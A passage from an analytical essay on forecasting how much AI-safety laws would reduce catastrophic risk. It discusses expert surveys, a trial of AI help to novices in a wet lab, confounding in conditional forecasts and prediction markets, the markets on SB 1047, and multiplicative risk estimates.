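Alexander Saeri, Michael Noetel and their colleagues made a much broader comparison in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts. They used the Delphi method, in which specialists answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

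For each risk, every participant spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no measures specific to AI. In the other scenario they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The experts received no further description of the policies. The average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 changed like this for four of the most severe risks:

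| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, an AI system pursuing the wrong goals, or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result.

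Saeri and Noetel's team deliberately kept the mitigations vague. They worried that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor people on a number whose practical meaning even specialists couldn't judge. They acknowledge that different experts may therefore have imagined different policies. One might have pictured mandatory testing before release, while another pictured voluntary commitments and better network security. The 9.5-point reduction is thus an average over unspecified policies. Even if every participant had a particular law in mind, that law could account for nearly all of the reduction or nearly none of it.

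The wording also assumes that the mitigations work to some degree, because an effort with no effect can't be cost-effective. The experts were therefore estimating how much risk remains after measures that work reasonably well, but a legislator needs to know whether a particular law would work. The team didn't ask which mitigations would be effective and suggests a separate Delphi study to find out.

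Severity ratings fell for all 24 risks by similar amounts, between 0.36 and 0.53 on a five-point scale, even though the risks range from bioweapons to inequality and environmental harm and respond to very different policies. This is worrying because it is what one would expect if participants applied a general discount for the fact that something was being done. The probability of catastrophe did fall most for the risks that started highest, but the team points out that those risks had more room to fall, and that the data can't distinguish this from a belief that they are easier to reduce.

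The comparison also depends on which policies "business as usual" includes. The EU AI Act was already law when the survey began, so the 21.5% may already include its benefit. Any benefit from an American bill that had not yet passed would appear only in the second number.

#### Why the 24 risks don't add up to a total

Adding the rows does not give the whole risk from AI, or the total benefit of mitigating it. The experts put 18 risks at 10% or more, so the sum would be at least 180%, which can't be a probability. If the 18 were independent, the chance that at least one happens would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they all described the same few disasters, the chance could be as low as the largest single figure, 21.5%. The team did not ask for this probability and expects the catastrophes to be correlated.

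The categories in the table overlap. The team notes that an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If a developer released the system early to beat a rival, competitive dynamics would also be a cause of the disaster. Preventing this one disaster could lower the risk in three rows, and adding the reductions would count it three times. The first, second and fourth rows sum to a reduction of about 28 percentage points, but the true reduction in the chance of at least one of these catastrophes might be no more than 10.

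The probabilities themselves are also open to doubt. An expert who had no idea how severe a harm would be and spread the 100 points evenly over the five severity levels would put 20% on catastrophe, which is close to the averages for the worst risks. We can't tell from the survey how many people answered this way, but any tendency towards an even split would raise estimates of rare outcomes. Each figure comes from between 34 and 163 people, because participants rated only the risks in their own field, and they may be especially worried about those. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a far higher threshold of about 800 million deaths.

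If forecasters overstate the risk by the same factor with and without the policy, the error inflates the reduction in percentage points but not the relative reduction. Someone who puts the baseline risk from dangerous capabilities at 1% could therefore apply the 44% relative reduction and get a reduction of 0.44 percentage points. That figure is for an unspecified bundle of effective measures, so it is at most a rough upper limit for an ordinary law aimed at that risk.

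### A 2023 workshop on restricting AI agents

In spring 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute gathered about 20 people for two days. The institute had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development. The participants were technical experts, policy experts, and forecasters with strong records on Metaculus. They started from four stories about the world in 2030, listed developments that would push the world towards each, and then forecast how policies would change the probability of those developments. Five or six people answered the typical question.

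The workshop took place shortly after the release of Auto-GPT, a program that repeatedly calls a language model to pursue a goal. Participants considered whether such agents might recursively improve themselves by rewriting the software "wrapper" around the model. One possible policy would stop models from accessing their own API, the interface through which programs send them requests. The median forecast for self-improvement was 90% without this policy and 67% with it. The forecast fell to 60% when the policy was combined with export controls on models, which would have made it illegal for anyone in the United States to openly release a model above a certain power.

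The policy here is at least a recognisable rule, and the difference is 23 percentage points, a relative difference of about a quarter. Metaculus concluded that making such a rule more likely could be a high-impact intervention for people worried about self-improving agents.

The workshop's other answers make the 23 points look doubtful. Participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance by 2027, and gave API restrictions together with export controls a 5% chance. So in five-sevenths of the cases where API restrictions exist, export controls exist as well. If one person held all these views, the 67% would have to be an average of the two kinds of case:

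5/7 × 60% + 2/7 × *x* = 67%

This gives *x* ≈ 85% for API restrictions alone. If that is right, the restrictions by themselves lower the probability by only 5 or 6 points, and most of the 23-point difference is confounding from cases where the government has also adopted export controls. The result is sensitive to the joint chance. If that were 4% instead of 5%, *x* would be about 76% and the restrictions would lower the probability by about 14 points. Medians from five or six people are not enough to support a calculation this fine or to justify treating 23 points as the effect of one rule.

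Self-improvement also wouldn't necessarily lead to catastrophe. Participants in the same workshop put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 2%, so they didn't expect most self-improving agents to cause a disaster on that scale by then. If every such catastrophe began with self-improving agents, and the probability of catastrophe fell in proportion to the probability of self-improvement, the full 23-point reduction would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 2% × 23/90, or 0.5 points. The effect would be smaller if only some of these catastrophes began that way.

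#### How the workshop's policy forecasts turned out

Several of the workshop's deadlines have passed. Participants gave a 15% chance that the United States would require developers to report large training runs by 2026. About six months after the workshop, on 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the government to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The forecast can't be scored clearly because Metaculus' account of the workshop gives only the short form of the question. If the question was whether the government would impose such a requirement, the answer is yes, and it happened surprisingly soon. If the question was whether a requirement would be in force in 2026, the order doesn't establish that the answer is yes.

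Forecasts of other policies that have come due were on the right side of 50%. Participants gave a 10% chance that the United States would limit the compute used in training runs by 2025, or 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and it adopted no such limit. They gave an 8.5% chance that an American president would publicly oppose an AI race by 2025, and the Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. The forecasts on usage-tracking firmware for chips and on a transparency treaty with China remain open, with deadlines in 2028 and 2030.

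A handful of results can't show whether these forecasters were good. Events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven, so a single one happening is little evidence that the forecasters were wrong. But the reporting requirement shows a problem with multiplying a policy's value by its chance of passing. A campaigner deciding how to spend money in 2023 would have multiplied the value of a reporting rule by 0.15, yet the rule came within months and then lasted little more than a year. A forecast that a policy will pass should include how long it is likely to last.

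The two conditional forecasts on compute limits are also hard to compare because the definition of a moderate catastrophe partly depends on how alarmed governments are. The workshop defined it as a disaster, or a series of disasters within 30 days, that leads a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. Alarmed governments are also more likely to pass restrictions, so the forecasts of 10% and 30% would differ somewhat even if the disaster itself changed nobody's mind.

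### Testing the forecasters against results

Nobody can score a forecast of a law's effect, but researchers have tested two of the beliefs behind such forecasts for biological risk. One is about how much AI helps a novice in the laboratory, and the other is about how soon AI would match specialists on a written test.

For the laboratory question, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 people while the non-profit Active Site was running a randomised trial. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks, the necessary materials and minimal instructions to carry out tasks related to reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models available in summer 2025, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards. The three core tasks were maintaining human cells, assembling DNA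 and producing a virus that researchers use to carry genes.

Because chance decided who got the models, the trial measures what access to AI caused. Here is what the median forecaster expected for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks, and what happened:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
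| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. All three groups overestimated how well the novices would do, and all three expected AI to help. The novices with AI did very slightly worse than the internet group, a difference well within chance. The percentages correspond to about five successes in the internet group and four in the AI group. These counts are too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI. But if the median forecast of 27% had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded.

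Parry and colleagues found the superforecasters more accurate than the specialists, but cautioned that the samples were small. That ranking is based on the estimated success rates themselves. Judging a policy requires estimating the difference between the rates with and without it, and people who estimate a risk well may not estimate that difference well. The contrast between the groups is weaker for the difference AI makes, with superforecasters expecting AI to add about 8 percentage points and virologists about 10. In relative terms, superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate and virologists expected it to raise the rate by a third, and by that measure the virologists were closer to the actual result.

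Forecasters erred in the opposite direction on the written test. Most participants in the epidemic study expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which tested this with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, OpenAI's o3 model reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. So specialists and superforecasters expected models to have this knowledge at least five years too late, and greatly overestimated what a novice could do with it.

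Raising all the estimates or lowering them all would not correct them. A policy triggered by a model's score on a written test would have taken effect much earlier than the forecasters expected, at a time when the trial found no measurable help for novices in the lab. A policy triggered by a hands-on trial would not have taken effect at all in 2025.

#### Did the conditional forecasts hold?

The early arrival of the virology result also allows a rough test of the conditional forecasts. The median expert in the epidemic study put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists. AI did match that team, so later surveys should have found a baseline nearer to 1.5% if experts had followed their own conditional forecast.

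When Parry and colleagues surveyed their 77 respondents after the virology result, the median risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the panels differed, the newer question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, and it isn't known how many respondents had heard about the test. But counting those extra outbreaks should, if anything, have raised the figure. Experts probably find a capability more alarming when they imagine it than after it has arrived and nothing terrible has followed. If so, the 1.25% risk for a world where half of non-experts can make influenza may also be too high, as may the estimate that safeguards would reduce that risk by 0.85 percentage points.

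A more charitable explanation is that respondents changed their minds about written tests. A model that can answer questions about failed experiments may still be little help to a beginner in the lab, and by late 2025 people following the field had more reason to distinguish answering questions from giving practical help. The estimates for hands-on ability are more consistent between the surveys. Parry and colleagues asked what the outbreak risk would be if half of the novices in such a trial completed the core tasks, and the median answer was 1.3%. That is almost the same as the 1.25% that the earlier panel gave for half of non-experts being able to make influenza, although the tasks are not equivalent and the surveys were worded differently.

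Learning the trial's result changed people's forecasts only slightly. Of the 65 who answered a second survey three months later, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Before the result, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. Afterwards, respondents' forecasts under hypothetical future results were much closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts between the surveys, so some of that convergence may be conformity. The 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately gave a lower risk, 0.18% before the result and 0.10% after.

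A small update is defensible because the trial tested beginners on a few steps with the models available one summer, while outbreak risk also includes laboratory accidents and trained attackers. But the trial shows how to use these forecasts for a policy. Researchers can ask respondents how risk depends on something measurable, measure it, and then use the risk respondents gave for that result. This avoids relying on respondents' guesses about when the capability will arrive.

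Parry and colleagues' respondents put the annual outbreak risk at about 0.3% if novices with AI succeeded 5% of the time, and at 0.7% if the success rate rose to 25% with AI and stayed at 5% without it. For illustration, a law that kept AI from giving novices this help would then lower the annual risk by up to 0.4 percentage points. The trial found no such help from the models of mid-2025, so the law would have had roughly no effect through this route at that time. For a repeat of the trial in 2030, respondents expected 11% of novices with AI to succeed. Linear interpolation between the two risk estimates gives an annual risk of 0.42% at that success rate. The law would then lower the risk by at most about 0.1 points a year, roughly a seventh of the 0.85 points from the epidemic study.

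The 11% is the least reliable figure here, because it comes from the kind of forecast that was off by five years on the virology test. If the models of 2030 enable half of novices to succeed, the same answers imply a benefit of about one percentage point a year. The expense of repeating the trial with newer models would be small compared with the harm of getting this figure wrong. The results would also improve an estimate of any law on biological misuse more than another survey asking experts to predict them.

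## Why risk after a law passes differs from the effect of the law

An accurate conditional forecast can still be a wrong estimate of a policy's effect. Forecasters might believe that a law halves the risk of an AI catastrophe and, without contradicting themselves, put the probability of catastrophe at 4.0% if the law passes and 1.8% if it fails.

Risk after a law passes differs from the law's effect because of confounding. Alarming developments make a catastrophe more likely and also make governments more likely to act, which is why the 2023 workshop's forecast of American limits on compute rose from 10% to 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe came first.

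### A worked example

Suppose the world is either calm or alarming, where "alarming" means that dangerous incidents are accumulating and AI developers are racing each other. The numbers in this example are invented.

| World | Probability | Chance that the law passes | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 30% | 80% | 10% | 5% |
| Calm | 70% | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |

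The law halves the risk in both worlds. It passes in 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31% of cases, and 24 of those 31 points come from the alarming world. Someone who learns only that the law has passed should therefore raise the probability of an alarming world from 30% to 77%. The risk in cases where the law passes is:

P(catastrophe | law) = (0.24 × 5% + 0.07 × 0.5%) / 0.31 ≈ 4.0%

The law fails in the other 69% of cases, and most of those are calm:

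P(catastrophe | no law) = (0.06 × 10% + 0.63 × 1%) / 0.69 ≈ 1.8%

If someone could decide whether the law passes regardless of the state of the world, their choice would not make the world any more or less alarming, so the weights would stay at 30% and 70%. The risk would be 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 0.5% = 1.85% with the law and 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.7% without it. The law's effect is therefore −1.85 percentage points, but subtracting the forecast conditional on no law from the forecast conditional on the law gives +2.2.

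Statisticians call the first calculation conditioning on the law and the second intervening to adopt it. They write the second with the word "do". If *w* stands for the state of the world, the two formulas are:

P(catastrophe | law) = Σ P(*w* | law) × P(catastrophe | law, *w*)

P(catastrophe | do(law)) = Σ P(*w*) × P(catastrophe | law, *w*)

Conditioning on a law passing and intervening to pass it differ only in how they weight possible worlds. Conditioning uses the mix of worlds in which laws like this pass, while intervening uses the mix as it stands before the decision. The same distinction matters in medicine. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, reports that people with high vitamin D are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low vitamin D. But people with high vitamin D are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, and randomised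 trials suggest that taking the vitamin helps only a little.

Confounding can also make a law look more effective than it is. If calm worlds are calm because their governments are competent, those governments may also be more likely to pass the law. Swapping the two chances of passing in the table, to 10% in the alarming world and 80% in the calm one, makes the risk 0.7% given the law and 6.9% given no law. The law then appears to reduce the risk by more than six percentage points, over three times its actual effect.

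The 1.85 points are an average over the world where the law passes and the world where it fails, which suits an analyst who doesn't yet know the outcome. Learning the outcome changes the estimate. In the original example, the law removes 4 points from a risk of about 8% in the world where legislators pass it, but would have removed only 0.9 points in the world where they reject it. An estimate of the effect of the SB 1047 veto should therefore start from the kind of world in which a governor vetoes such a bill.

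### Betting on what a law will do

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 4 cents then corresponds to a probability of about 4%. A conditional prediction market works the same way, except that traders get their money back if some other event, such as the passage of a law, does not happen.

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes governing by betting markets. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and traders would bet on its future value, once assuming a proposal becomes law and once assuming it doesn't. If market prices clearly imply higher welfare with the proposal, it becomes law. Hanson argues that betting rewards people who know something and discourages those who don't from taking part, while officials often ignore experts or choose the wrong ones.

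In the worked example, well-informed traders would pay 4.0 cents for a catastrophe contract conditional on the law passing and 1.8 cents for one conditional on it failing. A legislator who treated the difference between these prices as the law's effect would vote against a law that halves the risk. The traders would have made no mistake, because they make money by predicting what happens when their contract's condition is met.

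A 2022 prediction market about nuclear war had the same ambiguity. People betting play money put the chance of a nuclear launch that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, thinks a no-fly zone probably would raise the risk, because it would lead to clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft that could escalate. But the prices would also make sense if a no-fly zone only revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other risks.

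Governments can't solve the problem just by promising to follow the market. In one of Dynomight's thought experiments, traders bet on two coins, and the organiser tosses only the coin with the higher final price. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads, with probability 59%, or always lands tails. A is more likely to land heads, but a trader who expects others to discover which kind of coin B is before the market closes should pay nearly $1 for a contract that pays $1 if B lands heads. If B always lands heads, its price rises and the contract pays. Otherwise, its price collapses, the organiser tosses A, and the trader gets a refund.

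Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed the truth about coin B 24 hours before the close. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* reports that traders priced B far above A before the reveal, as Dynomight had predicted, but that the prices were right by the close. Coin B is like an untested AI law that either works very well or does nothing. As long as traders expect evidence about the law to arrive before the vote, they have reason to price it as though it will work.

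Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout formula fixes this problem as long as low-priced options lead to refunds. Two traders might agree about what would happen if their bets stand but disagree about what would happen otherwise. They should pay the same price for a contract, because neither gains or loses anything on a refunded bet, so no one can tell from the price which of them is right about the policy overall.

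Hanson accepts that the prices in both the coin market and a variant of it are badly biased. He thinks the flaw is minor, arguing that it occurs only if new information appears after traders set a price and before somebody decides.

### How far the remedies work

Deciding at random whether a law passes removes confounding. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) rates randomised trials as the cleanest way to remove selection bias because they change how the data arise instead of adjusting them afterwards. If a coin toss decided whether the law passed in the worked example, alarming worlds would make up 30% of each group, and the prices would be 1.85 cents with the law and 3.7 cents without it.

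A government doesn't have to let a coin decide every time. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the government decides however it likes, and on 20 the bets stand and a coin toss decides. *Replication Markets* (2020) has a similar scheme for choosing which scientific studies to repeat. In its simplest version, each study has a 5% chance of selection and payoffs on the selected ones are twenty times as large, so traders have a reason to think about all of them. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that honest forecasting isn't always profitable if the organiser simply picks the option with the best forecast, and that a partly random rule can make it profitable.

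Such schemes suit a funder choosing among many studies. A legislature has one AI bill in front of it, and its members won't let chance decide whether it passes if they believe it prevents mass deaths. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes a milder version that randomly rejects about 5% of the changes a government would otherwise have accepted. In the worked example, the bets would have to be conditional on the random rejection itself. If bets on "no law" cover every rejection, the few random ones raise the price only from 1.8 to 1.9 cents. If they cover only random rejections, the price is 8 cents, against 4 cents for the law, which shows that the law halves the risk. But a random rejection happens in only 1.6% of cases, so nearly all of those bets would be refunded.

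Trading until just before the decision is more practical. Hanson has recommended since 2006 that governments clearly announce when they will decide, so that traders needn't worry about new information arriving between their last trades and the decision. If everyone in the example knows just before the vote which world they are in, the prices will be 5 and 10 cents in the alarming world, or 0.5 and 1 cent in the calm one. Either pair of prices shows that the law halves the risk.

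To get an estimate months earlier, Scott Alexander suggests in *Mantic Monday* (2026) adding a second set of markets, in which people bet on what the first set's prices will be on the eve of the decision. In the example, the expected eve-of-decision prices are 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.85 cents with the law and 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 cents without it. Comparing these two prices gives the law's causal effect. Alexander's own example is an election in which an oil strike would both help one party win and raise growth. The ordinary conditional markets give the other party an advantage of 1.4 points of GDP, while the second set gives the true figure of 3.

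Both approaches fail if decision-makers know something just before the decision that traders don't. Alexander suspects this is an edge case. It is a more serious worry for AI policy because ministers could learn of a dangerous test result before anyone else. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, examines models before release. Hanson would publish what decision-makers know, or let people with access to it trade. I doubt many governments would let officials bet on classified findings, and publishing some findings, such as a method for attacking a power grid, could add to the risk.

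Forecasters can instead give separate answers for each thing the decision-makers might know. Dynomight describes four markets for a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive, covering outcomes with and without a dismissal, in and out of a recession. For the AI law, the four answers would be the four risks in the table above, which an analyst can weight by 30% and 70%. This works only if "alarming" captures everything that affects both the vote and the risk. The analyst also has to avoid conditioning on anything the law itself changes. For instance, comparing only worlds with the same number of serious AI incidents after the vote would hide whatever the law did to prevent incidents.

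Dynomight would still run more conditional markets but treat their prices sceptically, as one piece of evidence, like observational statistics. Hanson's answer is probably good enough for a decision on a fixed day about risks that everyone can see. But a bill on frontier models can spend months in a legislature while new models come out. For most of that time, the market sets a price before new information arrives, and the decision comes after both, which is the order Hanson warns against. He suggests opening a new market before each point at which a decision could be made, with waiting as one of the options. That would work for the last vote or the signature, though each market would need enough traders.

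### Why markets price remote catastrophes badly

Even if confounding were solved, nobody could collect winnings from a market on human extinction. A trader certain that AI will kill everyone by 2040 gains nothing by buying the contract, so its price is weak evidence of what traders believe. With a threshold of 100,000 deaths, nearly everyone would survive to be paid, so the market could at least settle.

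Long horizons also weaken traders' incentive to correct market prices. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI catastrophe happens by 2050, a trader thinks the true probability is 1%, and money invested elsewhere earns 4% a year. Over 24 years, a dollar invested elsewhere grows to about $2.56. The trader should buy "yes" only below 0.4 cents and "no" only below 39 cents, which corresponds to a "yes" price above 61 cents. Between those prices, the trader does better by investing elsewhere, and so has no reason to correct a price of 10% or even 50%. An exchange that paid interest on stakes would narrow this range. *The curve of AI death* makes the same criticism of existing markets on AI doom, where even people betting against catastrophe can earn more elsewhere. A conditional market weakens the incentive further, because the trader may wait years for the law to pass or fail and then only get the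 stake back.

Prediction markets can also misprice small probabilities. Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* describes how these markets generally tend to overstate the odds of unlikely events, and Hanson concedes such a bias where trading is costly. The overstatement cancels in the subtraction only if it is the same with and without the law. Suppose the true risk is 0.5% either way, but the price is 2 cents in the busier market and 3 cents in the quieter one. The law then appears to change the risk by one percentage point when it has no effect, and that error is ten times the 0.1-point effect that many real laws might plausibly have.

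More money might help, but traders have mostly bet on other subjects. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), written by a former technology chief of Metaculus, finds that about 90% of trading on the exchange Kalshi is sports betting. Kalshi and its rival Polymarket had a few dozen AI markets with $25 million in trades, on questions such as which company would have the top model on a given date. The article argues that these markets are not informative enough to help a policymaker choose an AI regulation. It also reports that Metaculus has tried conditional questions about policies, but potential users have not adopted them.

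### The markets on SB 1047

Manifold, a website where people bet play money, had several markets conditional on SB 1047. The one relevant to estimating risk was on whether an AI would cause $500 million in damage by the end of 2026 if the bill became law. The page for Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* lists this market by title as a related question, but doesn't show its price or volume. Even with a price, estimating the law's effect would also require the probability of the same damage if the bill did not become law.

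The markets with known prices were about side effects. Manifold's *Assuming SB 1047 is passed, will the "compute threshold" be raised* had 36 traders, 5,551 units of play money in trades and a price of 53%. Its rules void every bet if AI wipes out humanity before 2030, so its price says nothing about that outcome. By comparison, 28 traders moved about 33,000 units on whether the bill would become law at all, in Manifold's *Will California Senate Bill 1047 be enacted before October 1, 2024?*

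Manifold's *Will SB 1047 become law?*, a joint market with 17 traders and about 12,000 units, covered both whether the bill would become law and whether Meta would release its Llama 4 model, or an equivalent, under an open-source licence. Readers can use it to calculate the probability of a release if the bill became law and if it did not.

| | Open Llama 4 | No open Llama 4 | Chance of an open Llama 4 |
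|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law | 0.6% | 0.6% | 50% |
| SB 1047 does not become law | 93% | 6% | 94% |

The difference of 44 percentage points is a poor estimate of how much the bill would have cut the chance of an open Llama 4. Traders in this market were already discussing models that Meta released long after Newsom's veto, so the 1.2% in the top row was on an event that could no longer happen. The 50% comes from an even split of that 1.2%, which nobody had bothered to sell. At another time, when trades totaled 7,591 units, Manifold showed 4% and 4% in the top row and 71% and 21% in the bottom row, which made the difference 27 points.

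### Wording a question about a law's effect

Forecasting questions isolate a decision's effect better when the decision depends on as little as possible besides chance. Hanson's *Conditional Close Election Markets* gives the example of voters who prefer Republicans when war seems likely. War deaths might then be higher after Republican victories even if Republicans cause fewer of them. Hanson proposes making bets conditional on a close result as well as on the winner, because a few stray votes could have changed a close result.

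For a law, one would ask what the risk is if the bill passes by one vote and what it is if the bill fails by one vote. Suppose that in the worked example the vote is this close in 5% of alarming worlds and 2% of calm ones. The risk is then 5.7% if the bill fails and 2.8% if it passes. The law correctly appears to halve the risk, though both figures are higher than the overall 3.7% and 1.85% because close votes happen more often in alarming worlds. A law that barely passed could also be easier to repeal or attract less money for enforcement, so the answer may not apply to a law passed by a large majority.

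One person's choice, such as a governor's signature, also gives forecasters a clear moment of decision, but they can still learn something about the person from it. In another of Dynomight's examples, the chair of Tesla dismisses Elon Musk, which suggests that rumours that she hates him are true and that she may go on to damage the company. Similarly, a governor who signs an AI bill might be someone who would sign stricter bills later. The forecasting question should therefore hold constant what the governor knows and wants.

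Surveys have an advantage over markets here, because respondents can imagine a random decision that no government would ever make. A question about SB 1047 could read:

> Suppose that on 29 September 2024 Governor Newsom, knowing everything he actually knew, was evenly torn over SB 1047 and decided by tossing a coin. What is the probability that AI causes more than 100,000 deaths by the end of 2035 if he signed the bill because of the toss, and what is it if he vetoed the bill because of the toss?

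Researchers should also tell respondents that anything after the toss may differ, including what developers, Congress and other governments do. Otherwise, some respondents will leave out the offset. Researchers could randomly assign half the respondents to this wording and half to a plain "if SB 1047 becomes law". If the groups are large enough, a clear difference between their answers would show how much the plain wording distorts the estimate.

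## Building an estimate from the steps between a law and a catastrophe

Instead of asking forecasters for a law's effect directly, an analyst can multiply together the steps through which the law would lower the risk:

reduction in risk = baseline × reach × enforcement × added safety × (1 − offset)

Reach is the share of the baseline risk that passes through actors the law covers. Enforcement is the chance that the government enforces the law and keeps it in force. Added safety is the share of the covered risk that compliance removes, beyond what firms would have removed anyway. The offset is the share of the benefit that reactions to the law undo.

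### A pre-release testing law

Suppose a country with many leading AI developers requires them to test every frontier model for dangerous abilities before release and to fix what they find. Every input in this table is an assumption for illustration:

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5% | 5% | 20% |
| Reach | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Enforcement | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
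| Added safety | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Reduction before offset | 0.0012 points | 0.15 points | 3.8 points |

The central baseline matches the median expert's forecast of the probability that, if AI progress is rapid, an AI catastrophe will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. A reach of 0.6 means that 40% of the risk comes from sources outside the law's reach, namely foreign developers, small firms and models already in circulation.

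The 0.5 for enforcement is an average over possible futures. There might be a 40% chance that the law works throughout, a 40% chance that nobody ever enforces it, and a 20% chance that a later government repeals it when half the risk is still to come. That gives 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Added safety is only 0.1 because tests find some dangers and miss others, and many developers test their models already. At the high value of 0.3, testing would prevent nearly a third of the catastrophes that would otherwise come from covered developers, which is a generous estimate for a single law.

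If 30% of the benefit disappears, for example because some buyers turn to untested foreign models, the central estimate of the risk reduction falls from 0.15 to 0.105 percentage points, or about one chance in a thousand. For an event that kills 800 million people, a 0.105-point reduction saves 840,000 lives in expectation.

The high case is 3,200 times the low one. To see which assumption drives the spread, an analyst can change one at a time and leave the others at their central values:

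| Assumption changed | Reduction at its low value | Reduction at its high value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.015 points | 0.60 points | 40 |
| Added safety | 0.03 points | 0.45 points | 15 |
| Enforcement | 0.09 points | 0.24 points | 2.7 |
| Reach | 0.10 points | 0.20 points | 2 |

The estimate depends most on the baseline, but people drafting a testing law can do little to resolve disagreement about it. Once a reader has chosen a baseline, the estimate still varies 80-fold, mostly because of uncertainty about how much testing improves safety. Research on how testing changes developers' behavior would therefore narrow the estimate far more than research on which firms the law covers.

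### Means and medians of uncertain products

The low and high cases are extreme because they require all four assumptions to be low or all four to be high. If each assumption is instead equally likely to take any of its three values, independently of the others, there are 81 equally likely combinations. The reductions range from 0.006 to 1.1 points when the eight lowest and eight highest results are excluded. The median is about 0.1 points and the mean is 0.38 points.

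The mean is higher because multiplying uncertain factors produces larger errors above the central estimate than below it. If a central estimate of 0.15 points is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the true value is 0.015 or 1.5, which average 0.76. Of the 81 combinations, the nine with both the highest baseline and the highest added safety account for 56% of the mean. About three-quarters of the combinations fall below the mean.

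*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, applies this idea to the risk itself. It surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, asking how likely each of six steps to a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was. The steps came from a 2021 model by Carlsmith and run from strong incentives to build such systems to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%.

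The author then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, taking the answer for each step from a randomly picked respondent. About half of these forecasts put the risk below 3%, while about 5% put it at 50% or more. A single low answer makes the whole product small, because no other step can have a probability above one. The essay's headline figure, 1.6%, is a geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the odds together and takes the root. A few very high forecasts affect it much less than they affect the ordinary mean, which was about 9.6%.

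Some readers objected to using 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe. One pointed out that fair betting odds depend on the ordinary average of the risk across the worlds we might live in. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%, the chance of catastrophe is 15%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 2%. An insurer that covered many unrelated risks of this kind and based its premiums on 2% would go bankrupt, because about 15% of the policies would lead to claims.

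Another reader criticised shuffling answers between respondents. In this reader's example, Aida gives each of the six steps a 10% chance and Bjorn gives each 99%. Aida's overall risk is one in a million, Bjorn's is 94%, and the average is 47%. If a simulation picks Aida's or Bjorn's answer separately for each step, the average falls to 0.545⁶, or 2.6%, because nearly every artificial forecast contains some of Aida's low answers. But Aida and Bjorn presumably disagree because they understand the world differently, so a mixture of their answers may describe nobody's view.

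With each respondent's answers kept together, the essay's geometric figure rises from 1.6% to 2.3% and its ordinary mean from 9.6% to 17.3%, so the shuffling had removed nearly half of the average risk. The essay acknowledges that correlation between the steps is a serious weakness of the method, but still argues that the distribution of possible risks deserves more attention than any single figure. That seems right, because a funder might want one plan if the risk is 1% and a quite different one if it is 50%.

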